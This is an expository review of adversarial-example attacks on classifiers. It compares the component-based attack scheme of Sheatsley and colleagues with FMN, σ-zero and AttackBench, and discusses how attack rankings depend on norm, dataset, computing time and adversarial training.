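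The random start was designed for ℓ∞, where shifting every feature slightly uses no more of the budget than shifting one by the same amount. Under ℓ0, which counts the features changed, the same shift uses most of the budget before the attack's first step. On MNIST, with budgets scaled from 0 to 1, JSMA needed a budget of 0.17 to bring accuracy below 1 per cent, but 0.61 with a random start.

Adam interferes with the ℓ2 layer in a less obvious way, by making an ℓ2 attack partly an ℓ∞ attack. With DeepFool's surface on the three-feature linear model, the direction to the nearest boundary is always (−3, 1, 1). The ℓ2 layer keeps those proportions, but Adam then divides each entry by its own typical size, which turns the step into α · (−1, 1, 1). This is the sign rule for ℓ∞, and it reaches the boundary after an ℓ2 distance of 0.173 instead of 0.151. In a neural network the gradient changes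 from step to step, so the two rules won't coincide, but Adam still tends to move the step towards the sign rule.

The change of variables has the opposite effect on ℓ∞ attacks. The sign rule is useful because it moves features by equal amounts, but if the attack takes its sign step in w, the features move equally in w and very unequally in the image. This may help explain why Sheatsley and colleagues found that ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST did visibly worse with the change of variables than without it.

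FAB's pull towards the original input is not fully interchangeable across surfaces, because it relies on g_org, a projection onto the estimated boundary that most of the other surfaces do not calculate. The Space of Adversarial Strategies sets η to zero partly for this reason and partly because, in the original FAB results, the backward step mattered far more than the pull.

### What happened to the known attacks

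Setting η to zero also changed FAB, so the version in the study is DeepFool plus a backward step. On MNIST its curve nearly matches DeepFool's, which is some evidence about the backward step but very little about FAB as published.

Fixing the Carlini-Wagner constant λ at 1.0 probably matters more. The original attack finds λ by binary search, and Pintor and colleagues explain that attacks of this type need such tuning for each input to find the smallest change. Sheatsley and colleagues took their single value from the original paper's comparison of success rates and distances. This is sensible in a study that counts computing time against an attack, but for a comparison of distortion alone, it removes the search that the attack used to reduce distortion.

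JSMA, by contrast, seems to have performed better than in its original form, which switched pixels fully on or off. Sheatsley and colleagues found that this switching understated the attack's strength on many datasets. They also left out the versions of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner specialised for other norms, so that all attacks under a given norm would behave alike. JSMA was therefore the only known attack in the ℓ0 comparison.

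The paper claims that new combinations of attack components beat known attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues measured the budget each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1 per cent on MNIST. The best new ℓ0 attack needed 41 per cent less than JSMA, the best ℓ2 attack 50 per cent less than Carlini-Wagner, and the best ℓ∞ attack 8 per cent less than APGD-DLR.

The ℓ2 figure is the most impressive but the least reliable. Much of the gap comes from the change of variables. The study's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a budget of 0.24 with it and 0.17 without it, while the winning attack needed 0.12. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap would persist if the binary search were restored. For ℓ∞, the study lists no changes to the known attacks that would affect MNIST, and the margin is smaller, at 0.22 against 0.24. The ℓ∞ winner was also chosen from 192 candidates using the same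 data on which it was evaluated. The ℓ0 result is more reliable, provided the modified JSMA is at least as strong as the original, but it doesn't show how the winner compares with the ℓ0 version of Carlini-Wagner.

The experiments support the conclusion that the familiar attacks are not the best combinations of their own components. They don't show that the new attacks beat the familiar ones when those are run as their inventors would run them.

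### Attacks with a moving budget

A good test of any such scheme is an attack it was not built from. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues predates the scheme but isn't among the eight. It looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and does so by running projected gradient steps inside a limit that it keeps adjusting. Before each step, it resets the limit in one of these ways:

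- If the attack has not yet found a misclassified input, the limit becomes the size of the current change plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary.
- If the current input is misclassified, the limit shrinks by a fraction γ, and never exceeds the smallest successful change so far.
- If the attack has succeeded before but the current input is classified correctly, the limit grows by a fraction γ.

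The estimate in the first rule is the lead of the correct class divided by the size of the lead's gradient, much as in DeepFool. For the linear model under ℓ∞ it is 0.5/5 = 0.1, which is exact. After setting the limit, the attack steps against the gradient of the lead, trims the total change to fit the limit and clips the features to their valid range. Both γ and the step size decay along a cosine curve, so the input moves back and forth across the boundary by shrinking amounts. The attack returns the smallest successful change it found.

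FMN's loss, identity saliency map, norm layer and gradient-descent optimiser fit the scheme, but its moving limit does not. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that the norm layer could be extended to cover an earlier attack with an adaptive limit. However, their norm layer rescales a gradient, whereas FMN's limit acts on the accumulated change after the optimiser has moved the input. By their rule, the limit belongs in the traveler as a new part. The difference is clear in the original version of FMN, which scales its gradient in ℓ2 whichever norm limits the change. FMN can also start from an input that is already misclassified, which the random-start setting doesn't cover.

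Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, later split FMN into parts in a similar way, making the loss, the optimiser and the schedule for shrinking the step size interchangeable. They combined each of three losses with plain gradient descent under two schedules, and with Adam and its relative AdaMax under no schedule, for 12 configurations in total. They then tuned the numerical settings of each configuration separately for every attacked model, using 32 trial runs guided by a statistical model of which settings looked promising. Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack on the same 128 images.

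Their results, all for ℓ∞, show that an attack's performance also depends on how its settings are tuned, which the count of 576 leaves out. For gradient descent with the cosine schedule and the difference of logits ratio, the best initial step size ranged from 0.03 on one CIFAR-10 model to 0.20 on another, so a component that looks weak at one setting may need a different one. After tuning, the leading configurations performed similarly. On the first model in the study, gradient descent with either schedule and AdaMax, all using the same loss, produced median changes within 1 per cent of one another. The choice of loss seemed to matter more, since nearly all the top configurations used the difference of logits ratio.

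Mura and colleagues report that the tuned attack did better than the stronger of the two APGD attacks on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. But they switched off APGD's random start so that every attack would begin at the same point. Under the scheme, APGD without its random start is a closely related but different attack, so the caution about modified baselines also applies to this comparison.

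The ℓ0 attack of Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, departs further from the scheme. The ℓ0 norm gives an optimiser nothing to follow, since it jumps by 1 as soon as a feature moves at all. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ at 0.001, a change of 0.3 to one feature counts as 0.99 of a feature and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack divides the sum of these counts by the number of features, adds the correct class's lead, and lowers the total. It sets the lead to zero once the label flips. This loss closely resembles the Carlini-Wagner loss but measures the size of the change differently. Cinà and colleagues stress that there is no trade-off constant to tune, though the loss still contains a fixed one. If the whole loss is multiplied by the number of features, the lead's weight equals that number, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

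The smooth loss alone would fail because it leaves tiny changes on every feature, so after each step σ-zero resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the input is misclassified and falls while it is not. FMN's moving limit uses the same idea, but it limits the total change, whereas σ-zero's threshold sets the smallest permitted change to a feature.

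σ-zero also reverses the scheme's approach to ℓ0. The norm layer of Sheatsley and colleagues picks one feature at each step and moves only that. σ-zero divides the gradient by its largest entry, which keeps the proportions just as the ℓ2 layer does, moves every feature and then prunes. The attack was clearly better than FMN in the tests of Cinà and colleagues. Against one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist sparse changes, the median number of altered values fell from 52 to 32, and σ-zero used the same settings on every model. It took longer, at 0.43 seconds per image against 0.24. FMN ran at its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

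The scheme could include both designs if the traveler gained a component that controls the accumulated change. Even an on-off version of that component would double the number of attacks from 576 to 1,152, before counting step-size schedules or σ-zero's new loss. The division into surface and traveler still works reasonably well with these additions, but the 576 attacks are better seen as a sample of those that were easy to assemble in 2022 than as a full list of what an attacker could do.

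## Measuring attacks by distortion, computing time and distance from the best

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked attacks on MNIST by the budget each needed to bring the model's accuracy below 1 per cent. DeepFool and FAB remove nearly all of the accuracy with almost no distortion, but they never get it below 1 per cent. They therefore count as needing an infinite budget, and rank 136th and 137th of the 192 ℓ2 attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack ranks 69th, although accuracy falls much less steeply as its distortion increases. Sheatsley and colleagues admit that this result confounded them, and they take it as a reason to stop judging attacks by a single point on the curve of accuracy against distortion.

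The alternative is to use the whole **accuracy–budget curve**, which plots the model's accuracy under an attack against the attacker's budget. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs (its clean accuracy) and falls as the budget grows. Each of the usual measures uses only one point on it. The success rate at a fixed budget gives the curve's height there, the median distortion gives the budget at which half the attacks have succeeded, and the 1 per cent rule uses a point in the tail. The curves of two attacks can cross, so which attack is better can depend on the point chosen.

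### Adding computing time to the budget

The budget on the horizontal axis is usually distortion alone. Sheatsley and colleagues object that an attack which takes days to produce an adversarial example is of little use in a real-time setting, and that some attacks owe their small distortions to expensive searches or to the full Jacobian. They therefore add a charge for time:

B = ‖ε‖ₚ + θ · T

Here T is the time needed to compute the adversarial example, and θ is the weight given to time relative to distortion. At θ = 0 time is ignored, as in standard evaluations. At θ = 1 a unit of time counts as much as a unit of distortion, and at θ = 2 it counts twice as much. The experiments vary θ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

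The formula adds a distance to a duration, so the meaning of θ depends on their units. With θ = 1, each second adds one unit of distortion if T is in seconds, but a thousand if T is in milliseconds. The meaning of θ also depends on the norm. On MNIST, the largest possible change is 1 in ℓ∞, 28 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0, so one unit is the whole range under ℓ∞ but a single pixel under ℓ0. Sheatsley and colleagues scale their MNIST distortions to run from 0 to 1, which removes this difference between norms but doesn't determine the unit of time.

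Hardware has the same effect as θ. Suppose a slow attack needs a distortion of 0.10 and 0.3 seconds, and a fast one needs 0.25 and 0.1 seconds:

| Price of time | Cost of slow attack | Cost of fast attack |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | **0.10** | 0.25 |
| θ = 1 | 0.40 | **0.35** |
| θ = 2 | 0.70 | **0.45** |
| θ = 1, on a machine twice as fast | **0.25** | 0.30 |

At θ = 1, the fast attack wins on the first machine and loses on the second. A ranking at one value of θ therefore depends on the computer used. Rankings over a range of values are more useful, because a result that holds across the range is less likely to depend on the choice of units or computer.

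The way an attack is programmed can affect its running time as much as the hardware does. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) timed two implementations of APGDₜ, a form of APGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, under ℓ∞, the two were almost equally effective and made similar numbers of calls to the model, but one took 626 seconds and the other 169. The faster version comes from AdvLib, the only library tested that lets such an attack use a different budget for each input in a batch, which probably explains the gap. Three implementations of FMN, which sets its own limit for each input, all took between 263 and 271 seconds on the same model.

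Sheatsley and colleagues reduce this problem by building all 576 attacks in one framework and running them on one server, so any shortcut in the code is available to every attack. The attacks' running times can be compared with one another, but another laboratory would have to measure its own.

### The lower envelope and the area score

With a budget fixed, it is possible to ask whether any attack is best at every point. None of the 576 was. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore define a theoretical attack, the **Pareto Ensemble Attack** (PEA), which at each budget uses whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy. Its curve is the lower envelope of all the others. Writing acc_A(b) for the accuracy under attack A at budget b, the envelope and the score of attack A are

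acc_PEA(b) = min over all attacks of acc(b)

score of A = ∫ ( acc_A(b) − acc_PEA(b) ) db

The score is the area between the attack's curve and the envelope. A smaller area is better, and an attack that scores zero is at least as good as every other attack at every budget.

Take a model with a clean accuracy of 95 per cent and three attacks, measured at four budgets. Adding up the gaps at those budgets gives a rough version of the area:

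| Budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Summed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 15 | **20** |
| Attack B | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| Attack C | 85 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 120 |
| Envelope | 60 | 40 | 20 | 15 | |

Attack B is best at the smallest budget (0.1), A is best at every other budget, and C is never best. A ranks first overall because it trails the best attack only at 0.1, by 20 points.

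Now suppose that A needs computing time worth 0.2 of budget, while B and C need almost none. A can do nothing with a total budget of 0.1 or 0.2, and its old results arrive 0.2 later:

| Budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Summed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95 | 95 | 80 | 40 | 115 |
| Attack B | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | **0** |
| Attack C | 85 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| Envelope | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | |

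A falls from first to last. C's score halves, although C itself has not changed, because the envelope has moved up towards it. A real attack's computing time builds up gradually, so a time penalty would stretch its curve instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, but the ranking can change just as much.

The area under the curve is also the average, over inputs, of the smallest budget at which the attack fools the model, because each input adds to the model's accuracy until the budget reaches that amount. In this average, inputs the model already gets wrong count as zero, and inputs on which the attack always fails count as the largest budget tested. An attack's score is how much more budget it needs per input, on average, than the envelope implies.

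### The limits of the score

Sheatsley and colleagues point out that the envelope depends on the attacks used to build it. A score of zero means only that no attack in the set did better, and a stronger attack outside the set could leave every known attack with a large score. Adding that attack wouldn't change the order of the known attacks on a given model and range of budgets, because each score is the area under the attack's own curve minus the area under the envelope, which is the same for every attack. In the first table, the accuracies add up to 155 for A, 195 for B and 255 for C, and subtracting the envelope's 135 gives scores of 20, 60 and 120. A stronger attack would lower the envelope's total and raise all three scores by the same amount.

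The range of budgets, however, can change the order. In the second table, A only begins to work near the end of the measured range. If B and C stayed at 40 and 45 per cent while A fell to 20 and then 15, A would overtake B once the range reached 0.9. Someone has to choose where the range ends, and including very large budgets can make the results less meaningful. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, and failing to classify such an image is hardly a flaw in the classifier.

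The area also favours attacks that perform consistently, as Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge. They want this because it separates attacks that always do well from those that only sometimes do. An evaluator who cares about one budget may instead prefer the attack that is strongest at that budget, even if it is weaker at others. In the first table, B is the strongest attack at a budget of 0.1. An evaluator who tested only the overall winner at that budget would report an accuracy of 80 per cent, when an attacker using B could reduce it to 60 per cent.

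A more serious problem is that the PEA doesn't give the worst case even for the attacks it includes. As written, its formula compares whole sets of adversarial examples, one for each attack, and keeps the set on which the model's accuracy is lowest. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the inputs, and the halves don't overlap. Each attack leaves the model with 50 per cent accuracy, so the PEA does too. But an attacker who kept the better result for each input would reduce accuracy to 0 per cent. White-box attackers can do this easily, because they can run the model and see which altered inputs fool it.

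Choosing the best attack for each input is harder to combine with counting computing time. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which attack will work has to run several and spend time on all of them. The PEA counts only the time of the attack that turns out best at each budget, as though the attacker had known which one to choose. At θ = 0, where time isn't counted, this makes no difference, and choosing the best attack for each input clearly gives the better estimate of the worst case.

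### AttackBench's optimality score

AttackBench makes that choice. For each input, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found, and they use these distances to draw the curve of an empirical best attack. They then give each real attack a score, called local optimality, for each model:

( ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve ) / ( ρ · ε₀ − area under the best curve )

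Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no input correctly classified. Both areas stop at ε₀. (The printed formula has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ, but that accuracy is zero by definition, and the accompanying text describes clean accuracy.) An attack scores 1 if it matches the best distance on every input, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀. An attack's average score over all models is its global optimality, which determines its rank.

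If the range ends at 0.4 and we use the envelope from the first table, A would score 0.92, B 0.76 and C 0.51. The area score gives the same order because both measures depend on the area under the attack's own curve. The new score is easier to read because 0.92 can be interpreted without knowing the model, unlike a summed gap of 20.

The scaling also has a weakness, because ε₀ is set by the single input that is hardest to attack. Dividing through by ρ turns the formula into (ε₀ − d) / (ε₀ − d*), where d and d* are the average distances for the attack and for the best attack, over the inputs the model initially gets right. If d is 0.12, d* is 0.10 and ε₀ is 0.20, the score is 80 per cent. One unusually hard input among thousands could raise ε₀ to 1.0 while hardly moving the averages, and the same attack would then score 98 per cent. A high score may therefore reflect an unusual input as well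 as a strong attack, and small differences between scores on different models don't mean much.

Cinà and colleagues also treat computation differently, limiting each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per input. This total includes forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute gradients, and it is enough for 1,000 steps of a simple attack. A software wrapper around the model counts the passes. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example the attack finds, because some implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

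Counting passes avoids the problem of units, and the count doesn't depend on the hardware. But the limit only sets a maximum, and attacks aren't penalized for using more passes within it. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, the original DeepFool code used about 28 passes per input and scored 67 per cent, while the leading attack used over 1,100 and scored 98.9 per cent. The passes DeepFool saved don't improve its local optimality, but they would improve its result under the extended budget of Sheatsley and colleagues at any θ above zero. AttackBench reports passes and running times beside the score for readers to weigh.

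To score attacks designed to do the most damage within a fixed budget on smallest distances, AttackBench runs each of them ten times per input. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower bound, then narrows the gap by binary search. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets roughly a tenth of the steps available to an attack that looks for the smallest change directly.

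### The ranking

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. The CIFAR-10 tests use the full test set and five models: one undefended, two adversarially trained, one with a certified defence and one whose defence obscures its gradients. The ImageNet tests use 5,000 images, fewer attacks and four models, three of them adversarially trained. All attacks are untargeted, and nearly all use their default settings. The benchmark includes the three norms already described and ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

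| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD-ℓ1 (90.9%) | APGD-ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | DDN (92.9%) | APGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | APGDₜ (97.6%) | APGD (97.5%) | APGDₜ |

PDPGD is a gradient attack that handles the size of the change as a separate part of the optimisation. DDN is an earlier relative of FMN that also adjusts a limit on the total change as it runs. The clearest winner is σ-zero, one of the attacks that need an extra part to fit the division into surface and traveler. So the strongest ℓ0 attack that AttackBench tested is not among the 576. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the leading attacks are too close to rank.

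Researchers behind AttackBench helped invent the winning attacks under both ℓ0 and ℓ2. The metric leaves little room for favouritism, and the code is public, but these researchers had already used the 1,000-step limit in earlier papers on their own attacks. Fixed-budget attacks such as APGD had to divide the same 1,000 steps among ten runs, which makes APGD's near tie with DDN more impressive.

AttackBench also tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Sheatsley and colleagues weakened by fixing its constant λ. Cinà and colleagues kept the search for λ but shortened it to fit within the 2,000 passes. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the attack's best implementation scored 96 per cent, about three points behind the leading attack. This suggests that the attack is fairly close to the best when it searches for λ. However, the dataset and measure differ from those in the MNIST comparison, so the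 result doesn't show how far the original attack would have trailed the best there.

No attack reached 100 per cent overall. On the model with the certified defence, the best ℓ2 attack reached only 88.7 per cent, so other attacks found smaller changes for many inputs. Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can improve an evaluation, which is the idea behind AutoAttack.

An average over models can also hide a very low score on one of them. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of FAB averaged about 78 per cent over the five CIFAR-10 models. It scored between 96.6 and 98.4 per cent on four of them, but only 0.6 per cent on the fifth, whose defence obscures gradients. It fooled that model on 99.9 per cent of inputs, but only with changes far larger than necessary.

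### One attack, several implementations

Implementations of the same attack often differ more from each other than the leading attacks do. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, under ℓ2, PGD scored 94.9 per cent in the TorchAttacks library, 93.3 in ART, 86.4 in Foolbox and 29.4 in AdvLib. All four versions eventually fooled the model on at least 99.9 per cent of inputs, so a success rate without a budget would have shown no difference. AdvLib's low score is surprising because its versions of several other attacks are among the best. An evaluator therefore can't safely use one library for every attack.

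Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular choices in the code. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original APGD scored 90.9 per cent and ART's version about 26 per cent. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts might help an attack with unlimited time, but here they make each trial of a budget use more passes, so the allowance runs out before the search reaches the smaller budgets.

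On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9 per cent under ℓ2 and 97 under ℓ∞, while the original version scored 36.2 and 39.1. By default, AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio as its loss and the original uses cross-entropy. In the scheme of Sheatsley and colleagues, these would be two attacks with different surfaces. The difference in loss may explain only part of the gap, since Cinà and colleagues did not swap the losses to test this and the original version did very well on CIFAR-10.

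Other problems were coding errors. TorchAttacks' DeepFool could fail on a batch of inputs because of an indexing mistake, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed while trimming its changes. Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner were only inefficient. They computed the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtracted them, which takes two backward passes when one is enough. If the number of passes is limited, the attack can then take fewer steps.

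Some scores in AttackBench's own tables also don't match its formula. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on each CIFAR-10 model. It evidently never ran, and its recorded successes were presumably inputs that the models already got wrong. By the formula it should score zero, but its listed scores lie between 56 and 71 per cent. DeepRobust's PGD succeeded on only 9.5 per cent of inputs on the adversarially trained model above, yet it scores 67.6 per cent and ranks well above the AdvLib version, which succeeded on all of them. The software probably handles failed inputs differently from the printed definition. The leading attacks fail on very few inputs, so their scores should be sound, but the lower part of the ranking needs to be read together with the success rates.

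Sheatsley and colleagues avoid most differences between libraries by writing every attack in a single framework. This is the better way to compare components, because two attacks that differ only in their loss share the rest of their code. But each known attack then appears in just one version, and AttackBench shows how far a single version can be from the best available. For someone testing a defence, the quality of the code matters at least as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences against attacks the literature doesn't normally use, since a defence tested only against the usual ones may look stronger than it is.

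## How attack rankings change with norm, dataset and defence

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked their 576 attacks under many different conditions to see whether the same few were always strongest, which would let a defender find those attacks once and use them to test every model. They concluded that attack performance is "highly contextual", since the best attacks under one norm, on one dataset or against one kind of model often did badly elsewhere. Later studies of larger models have found more stable results, but they vary fewer conditions.

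### The design of the experiment

All 576 attacks are untargeted and white-box. Sheatsley and colleagues ran each one for up to 1,000 iterations, though the vast majority settled in fewer than 100, and took the median of ten trials. They used seven datasets, with one network design for each:

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Features | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Web pages | 48 | One hidden layer of 15 units |
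| NSL-KDD | Network traffic | 41 | Hidden layers of 60 and 32 units |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network traffic | 48 | One hidden layer of 15 units |
| MalMem | Programs, from memory dumps | 58 | One hidden layer of 32 units |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 | Two convolutional layers, then 128 units |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 784 | Two convolutional layers, then 512 units |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs | 3,072 | About a dozen convolutional layers, then 512 units |

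Some of these datasets can be compared in pairs. NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 contain different records of network traffic, but both are used for detecting intrusions. Fashion-MNIST has the same number and size of images as MNIST, so comparing the two tests whether changing only the subject of the images affects the attacks.

Each dataset has an ordinary model and a robust one trained on PGD attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues ran every attack ten times on each of the 14 models, for a total of more than 80,000 runs. For each model, they ranked the attacks by the area between each attack's accuracy–budget curve and the envelope of the best attacks. They repeated this for each norm and for values of θ, the weight on computing time, from 0 to 2. Each ranking includes all 576 attacks, so the ℓ2 rankings include attacks whose norm layer suits ℓ0 or ℓ∞.

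### New attacks against known ones on MNIST

Sheatsley and colleagues began with the more traditional measure, the budget an attack needs to bring accuracy below 1 per cent. In this comparison, the 192 attacks built for each norm compete only with one another. The winners were:

| Norm | Winner | Optimiser | Loss | Saliency map | Budget | Best known attack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
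| ℓ0 | ATK171 | Adam | Difference of logits ratio | None | 0.10 | JSMA (0.17) | 41% |
| ℓ2 | ATK460 | Momentum Best Start | Difference of logits ratio | None | 0.12 | Carlini-Wagner (0.24) | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | ATK449 | Momentum Best Start | Cross-entropy | DeepFool | 0.22 | APGD-DLR (0.24) | 8% |

None of the three uses a random start or a change of variables. They also share first place with other attacks, because the paper gives budgets only to the nearest hundredth. Seven attacks tie under ℓ0, and three of those differ only in their optimiser. The two that tie under ℓ2 differ only in the random start. Four tie under ℓ∞. One of these combines DeepFool's surface, the sign rule and plain gradient steps, so at least one of the winning "new" attacks closely resembles the ℓ∞ attack in the original DeepFool paper.

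Under ℓ∞, the top-ranked attack needed a budget only 0.02 smaller than APGD-DLR's, while APGD-DLR's was 0.05 smaller than PGD's, so choosing among known attacks mattered more than switching to a new one. BIM, APGD-CE and PGD ranked 40th, 48th and 49th, with budgets of 0.28 or 0.29.

Under ℓ0, JSMA ranks 32nd in the paper's text and 30th in its tables. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because JSMA ties with five other attacks at 0.17 and the six together occupy places 28 to 33. The next attack needs a much larger budget, 0.60, because it and the others in its group use a random start. Only 34 per cent of the ℓ0 attacks ever brought accuracy below 1 per cent.

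DeepFool and FAB had steep curves but counted as failures because they didn't work on a few images and the 1 per cent rule is pass or fail. In the full ranking, DeepFool's surface passes the test at a budget of 0.16 when Adam replaces plain gradient steps, well ahead of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It also passes at 0.20 with plain steps and a change of variables. So the surface can lead to an adversarial example for nearly every image, and the original optimiser apparently gets stuck on some of them.

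FAB's failure probably has more to do with its optimiser, Backward SGD, since all 144 attacks that use it failed the test, whatever their norm. Backward SGD pulls a misclassified input back towards the original, and this can carry it across the boundary into the correct class again. If the evaluation scored each attack's current inputs and not the best ones it had found, some inputs would always be on the wrong side for the attacker. (In their text, Sheatsley and colleagues credit Backward SGD with some of the best ℓ∞ results. Their own list of attacks shows that those attacks used Momentum Best Start or plain steps.)

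### Measuring how well two rankings agree

To compare rankings, Sheatsley and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation. For n attacks without ties, it is

1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between an attack's ranks in the two lists. Suppose five attacks finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one model and B, A, C, E, D on another. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1.

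The correlation counts all 576 attacks equally, but a defender mostly cares about the strongest few. Suppose the ten best attacks on one model became the ten worst on another, and the other 566 moved up ten places. The correlation would still be 0.90. So a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the best attacks on one model will be any good on another, and a low one could be due mainly to changes among attacks that no one would use.

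Sheatsley and colleagues report median correlations over the ten trials, mostly as heat maps in which a lighter shade means closer agreement. This makes it hard to put exact numbers on their verbal summaries, such as "moderately". They found that separate trials gave very similar rankings, so randomness in the attacks is unlikely to explain the large differences.

### Norms and computing time

On MNIST, attack rankings agreed well within a norm but poorly between norms, with the worst agreement between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The within-norm comparisons used the same attacks on the same model and varied only the weight given to computing time.

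Some of the disagreement between norms follows from the design. A third of the attacks have an ℓ0 layer and move one feature at a time, often a long way, which produces a small ℓ0 distance but a large ℓ∞ distance. Another third move every feature by the same small amount, which produces a small ℓ∞ distance but a large ℓ0 distance. Since every ranking includes both kinds, the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ rankings would disagree even if the other components worked equally well under both norms.

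The MNIST budgets allow a fairer comparison, because an attack can be set beside its counterparts with the same components and a different norm layer. For the three winners, the budgets needed to get below 1 per cent accuracy were:

| Components | ℓ0 layer | ℓ2 layer | ℓ∞ layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, difference of logits ratio, no map | **0.10** | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Momentum Best Start, difference of logits ratio, no map | **0.10** | **0.12** | 0.23 |
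| Momentum Best Start, cross-entropy, DeepFool map | 0.13 | Failed | **0.22** |

Bold marks a first or joint first place. The combination in the middle row transfers very well between norms, since it is joint first under two and within 0.01 of first under the third. The others transfer less well. The ℓ0 winner needs nearly twice the best budget under ℓ∞, and the ℓ∞ winner never passes the test under ℓ2. The norm therefore affects which components work well together, but an attacker who changes the norm layer to suit the budget can keep more of a good attack than the correlations suggest. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a single model and use the crude 1 per cent rule.

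The effect of counting computing time also depended on the norm:

- Under ℓ∞ it made little difference, and the attacks that did well with time ignored also did well at θ = 2.
- Under ℓ2 the rankings drifted apart gradually as θ increased.
- Under ℓ0 a ranking that counted time at all was quite different from one that ignored it.

The sharp change under ℓ0 may come from attacks designed for the other norms. Those attacks tend to alter most of an image at their first step, so they all produce similar, very large ℓ0 distances. Little separates them when running time is ignored, so their order can depend on running time once it is included. Sheatsley and colleagues did not test this explanation. The meaning of θ depends on the unit of time and the hardware, so the contrast between norms is more informative than the value of θ at which a ranking changes.

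### From one dataset to another

Attack rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't match those on any other dataset under any norm. Across the other six datasets, rankings agreed closely under ℓ0 and moderately under ℓ2. Counting computing time hardly changed the agreement under ℓ0.

Under ℓ∞, how well attack rankings carried over between datasets depended on the type of data. Rankings carried over almost perfectly from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST, and from NSL-KDD to UNSW-NB15. Attacks that did well on Phishing and MalMem carried over somewhat better to other non-image data, especially UNSW-NB15, than to images. This suggests that attacks chosen on one intrusion detector can give defenders a reasonable starting point for another. Giving more weight to time gradually weakened the agreement between datasets.

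Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the behaviour of CIFAR-10 to its number of features, about four times that of the next largest datasets. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the number of features from several other differences. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset of colour photographs, and its network is far deeper than the others and the only one trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Running the same attacks on shrunken CIFAR-10 images, or on several networks for the same images, would help to isolate the cause. Differences in results between the other datasets may also come from their networks as well as their data.

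The difference of logits ratio could also have affected the comparison. A quarter of the attacks (144) use this loss, and the substitute for two-class data, as printed, gives them no direction to follow. If the code matches the description, many of these attacks were severely weakened on datasets such as Phishing. That would make the two-class datasets look more like one another and less like the image datasets, for a reason unrelated to web pages or network traffic. This problem can't explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which both have ten classes.

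### From ordinary to adversarially trained models

The largest change in attack rankings in the study came from adversarial training. On MNIST, under ℓ2 and with time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained model. Ten attacks picked at random would typically have a median rank near 288th. The ten best attacks were therefore much worse than a random choice against the adversarially trained model, and a defender who tested it with them could easily overestimate its robustness.

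That figure is an example that Sheatsley and colleagues chose from about 420 combinations of dataset, norm and time weight, and they may well have chosen a striking one. The ten attacks are also unlikely to be independent evidence. Leading attacks often share most of their components, as the two ℓ2 winners on MNIST do, so one component that works badly on the robust model could make several of them perform worse.

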